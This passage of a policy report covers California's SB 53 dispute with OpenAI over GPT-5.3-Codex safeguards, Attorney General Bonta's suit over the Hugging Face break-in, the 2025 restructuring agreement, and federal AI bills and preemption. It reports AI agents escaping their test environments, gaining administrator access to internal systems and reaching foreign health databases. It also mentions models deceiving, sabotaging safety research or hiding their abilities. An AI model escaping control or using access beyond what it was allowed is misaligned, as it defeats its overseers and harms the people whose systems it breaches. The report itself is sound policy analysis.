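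The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking that framework and therefore the law, an accusation OpenAI disputes (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The framework required models with high cybersecurity risk to have safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

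OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when a model combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report it published with the model. According to OpenAI, tests and its own experts' judgement showed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. But the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

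Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework was clear and that OpenAI had not followed it. The Midas Project said that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks without help. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, thought a breach would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no fine or court ruling over the release appears to have followed. The office may have investigated and found nothing, decided the case was too hard to win, or never looked into it, so the lack of a penalty does not show that OpenAI complied with the law.

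### How a self-written rule becomes hard to enforce

To win a case over GPT-5.3-Codex, the attorney general would first have to persuade a judge that hacking ability alone was enough to require the safeguards under OpenAI's framework. If the judge accepted OpenAI's reading instead, the state would have to prove that the model also had long-range autonomy, although no agreed test for it exists. OpenAI would have most of the evidence on both points, because its staff wrote the framework and ran the tests.

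SB 53's exception for reasonable, good-faith statements does not excuse a company for breaking its framework. But if a promise in the framework is unclear, a court could still accept the company's honest reading of it and find no violation. Judges often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would help the state. When penalties are at stake, however, they often give the defendant the benefit of the doubt. No court has yet decided which approach applies to a safety framework.

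OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute by adding a few words about autonomy to its framework before the release, which would not have needed anyone's approval. A company can therefore break the law with a release that would have been legal if it had remembered to edit its own rules first.

A state could fix much of this without choosing the safety measures itself. It could require each company to state in its framework which test result triggers each safeguard, and to apply the safeguard wherever the framework leaves a gap. A company that wanted a narrower reading would have to publish it some weeks before a release. Outsiders could then spot a breach as easily as they spotted xAI's.

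### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and the public nuisance law, which lets the state act against conditions that endanger a whole community. Neither law requires a critical safety incident as SB 53 defines it, so Bonta does not have to show that anyone was hurt.

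Bonta accuses OpenAI of deliberately leaving out or removing safeguards that its public products have, then testing models it knew were dangerous in an environment they could escape from. He also alleges that the company misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

The complaint lists other targets of OpenAI's agents, including foreign government databases with sensitive health information. Agents also allegedly gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 defines an incident narrowly, so OpenAI probably didn't have to report most of these events. Without more detail, outsiders can't tell how many were serious.

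Bonta also says that OpenAI resisted his subpoenas. In his account, the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and sent public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, the state had to sue to get the kind of records that OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to read in its offices.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He also said that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That complaint is fair, since Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their models. But it is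 weaker as a legal defence, because a problem every laboratory knows about is easier to foresee.

#### What the state could win

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money that people and organisations lost, and give up profits from the conduct. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

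That amount is much smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but courts can count many violations of the unfair competition law in a single case. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, which the trial judge had calculated at $1,250 per misleading communication. If a court found that OpenAI had made a misleading safety statement to 100,000 Californians and counted each recipient as a separate violation, the maximum would be $250 million per defendant. Florida's suit over ChatGPT seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

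A court order could matter more than the money. A judge could forbid certain tests until OpenAI had secured its test environment, or appoint an outside monitor. If OpenAI disobeyed, it would be in contempt of court. Orders can also increase the penalty for later misconduct. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking a 2012 privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission.

The nuisance claim is less certain than the deception claim. California courts have accepted nuisance claims against companies that promoted a product they knew to be hazardous, and three former makers of lead paint agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million to settle one. But lead paint was already in thousands of homes, while Bonta has to argue that unsafe testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet, although the known damage was limited. The deception claim is more conventional because a court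 can compare what OpenAI promised with what its staff did.

### The 2025 restructuring agreement

California already had a separate agreement with OpenAI. The company began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general oversee how charities use their assets, so OpenAI needed California and Delaware not to object when it wanted to restructure to raise money more easily. California Attorney General Bonta said he had secured concessions to prioritise safety and protect the charitable assets (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

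The agreement left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the business. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises Politico's reporting, the agreement is binding and requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. No state frontier law requires a company to have a body with that power.

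But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the company, notes that the agreement gave the Foundation a year to add a director who does not sit on both boards. The Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The website concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent.

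The agreement gave Bonta a continuing relationship with OpenAI before the break-in. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that his office had told OpenAI of its "ongoing interest" in the safety of the company's products. The November suit names both the Foundation and the business as defendants, but its title page cites the two general statutes, so the state can win without proving that OpenAI broke the agreement.

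An agreement like this can be much stricter than a statute because the company needs something from the state in return. But California could bargain with OpenAI only because OpenAI began as a charity, and the state has no similar leverage over Google or Meta.

### What the federal bills would add

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Seven weeks later they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to the date on a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

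Hashim and colleagues compare these two bills with the SAFE AI Act draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The table also includes a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published in October. The Next Web describes it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

| Proposal | Who inspects | How the government could stop a model | State laws |
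|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | It could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Stronger ones survive |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer would need approval before release | Stronger ones survive |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous; models would have to meet federal standards | Stronger ones survive |
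| Anthropic's leaked bill | Evaluators who need no licence | The government would have to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | It would override some |

The bills differ most in who has to prove what. Suppose testers find that a model sometimes helps with a biological weapon, but they can't say how likely an attack is. Under the MONITOR Act, that doubt would delay the release, because the developer would need approval first. Under Anthropic's bill, the government would have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, so the same doubt would make the release harder to block. Requiring a court's agreement protects companies from an official who blocks a model for political reasons, but evidence of an imminent catastrophe may arrive too late to be useful.

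Blocking a model would also punish a developer far more than a state fine, since even a short delay can cost millions. Besides its liability rule, the SAFE AI draft would let federal officials limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. It would also let them require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

Rules that start at release would struggle to cover the Hugging Face break-in, because an unreleased prototype did most of the hacking. The SAFE AI draft covers it best, since government evaluators would test models before internal use as well. But a prototype can escape during training, before the company considers it deployed.

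The regulator would also need enough skilled people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a compulsory check before release binds companies only as far as CAISI, the federal testing centre, has the staff and tools to carry it out. It adds that because there are roughly five frontier laboratories, the government might test models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could.

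OpenAI supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, including mandatory independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic said its bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. This Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to introduce their bills again. The SAFE AI draft has one Republican backer. If it passed, the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

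### Should federal law replace the state laws?

Congress can override state law by setting a floor, as it does with the minimum wage, and letting states demand more, or by setting a ceiling that states may not exceed. A ceiling can block state lawsuits as well as state regulations. In 2008, for example, the Supreme Court held that federal approval of certain medical devices barred most state-law claims by patients those devices had injured.

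Federal and state officials have been fighting since 2025 over whether the federal government should override state AI laws. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. In November, 36 attorneys general from both parties opposed another attempt at a ban, this time in a defence bill (California Attorney General's Office, *Bonta Sounds Alarm*, 2025). In December, California Attorney General Bonta and 23 others objected to a suggestion that the Federal Communications Commission could override state AI laws (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). That month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, because an executive order alone can't repeal them.

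The draft Great American AI Act revived the question of federal preemption by proposing to block state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Supporters of a single national rule argue that developers sell the same model in every state, so the strictest state's rules in effect apply nationwide. The original FRONTIER Act's sponsors wanted uniform standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The federal government also has classified knowledge about hacking and weapons that a state emergency office lacks. According to CSIS, federal opposition to state frontier laws has come from concern that overregulation would slow AI development.

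Opponents reply that Congress has a poor record of passing technology laws, so states may lose their rules and get little in return. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call (republished by ArcaMax) that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it overrides state laws so broadly.

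The complaint that state laws create a patchwork is weak for the three existing frontier laws, which share most of their text. It would be stronger if California passed AB 1, with its lower thresholds and state-assigned evaluators, and other states chose different systems. Even then, Congress could wait to override the state rules until equivalent federal duties were in force. If it overrode them on the day a federal law passed but gave companies 18 months to comply, neither set of rules would apply during those 18 months.

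Which cases survive an override would also depend on its wording. The ban in the Great American AI Act draft focused on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. SB 53 is such a law. California's unfair competition and nuisance laws apply to every business, so Bonta's suit against OpenAI would have a good chance of continuing. OpenAI could still argue that the state was using general laws to regulate how the company trains and tests models, and a court would have to decide whether Congress had meant to stop that too.
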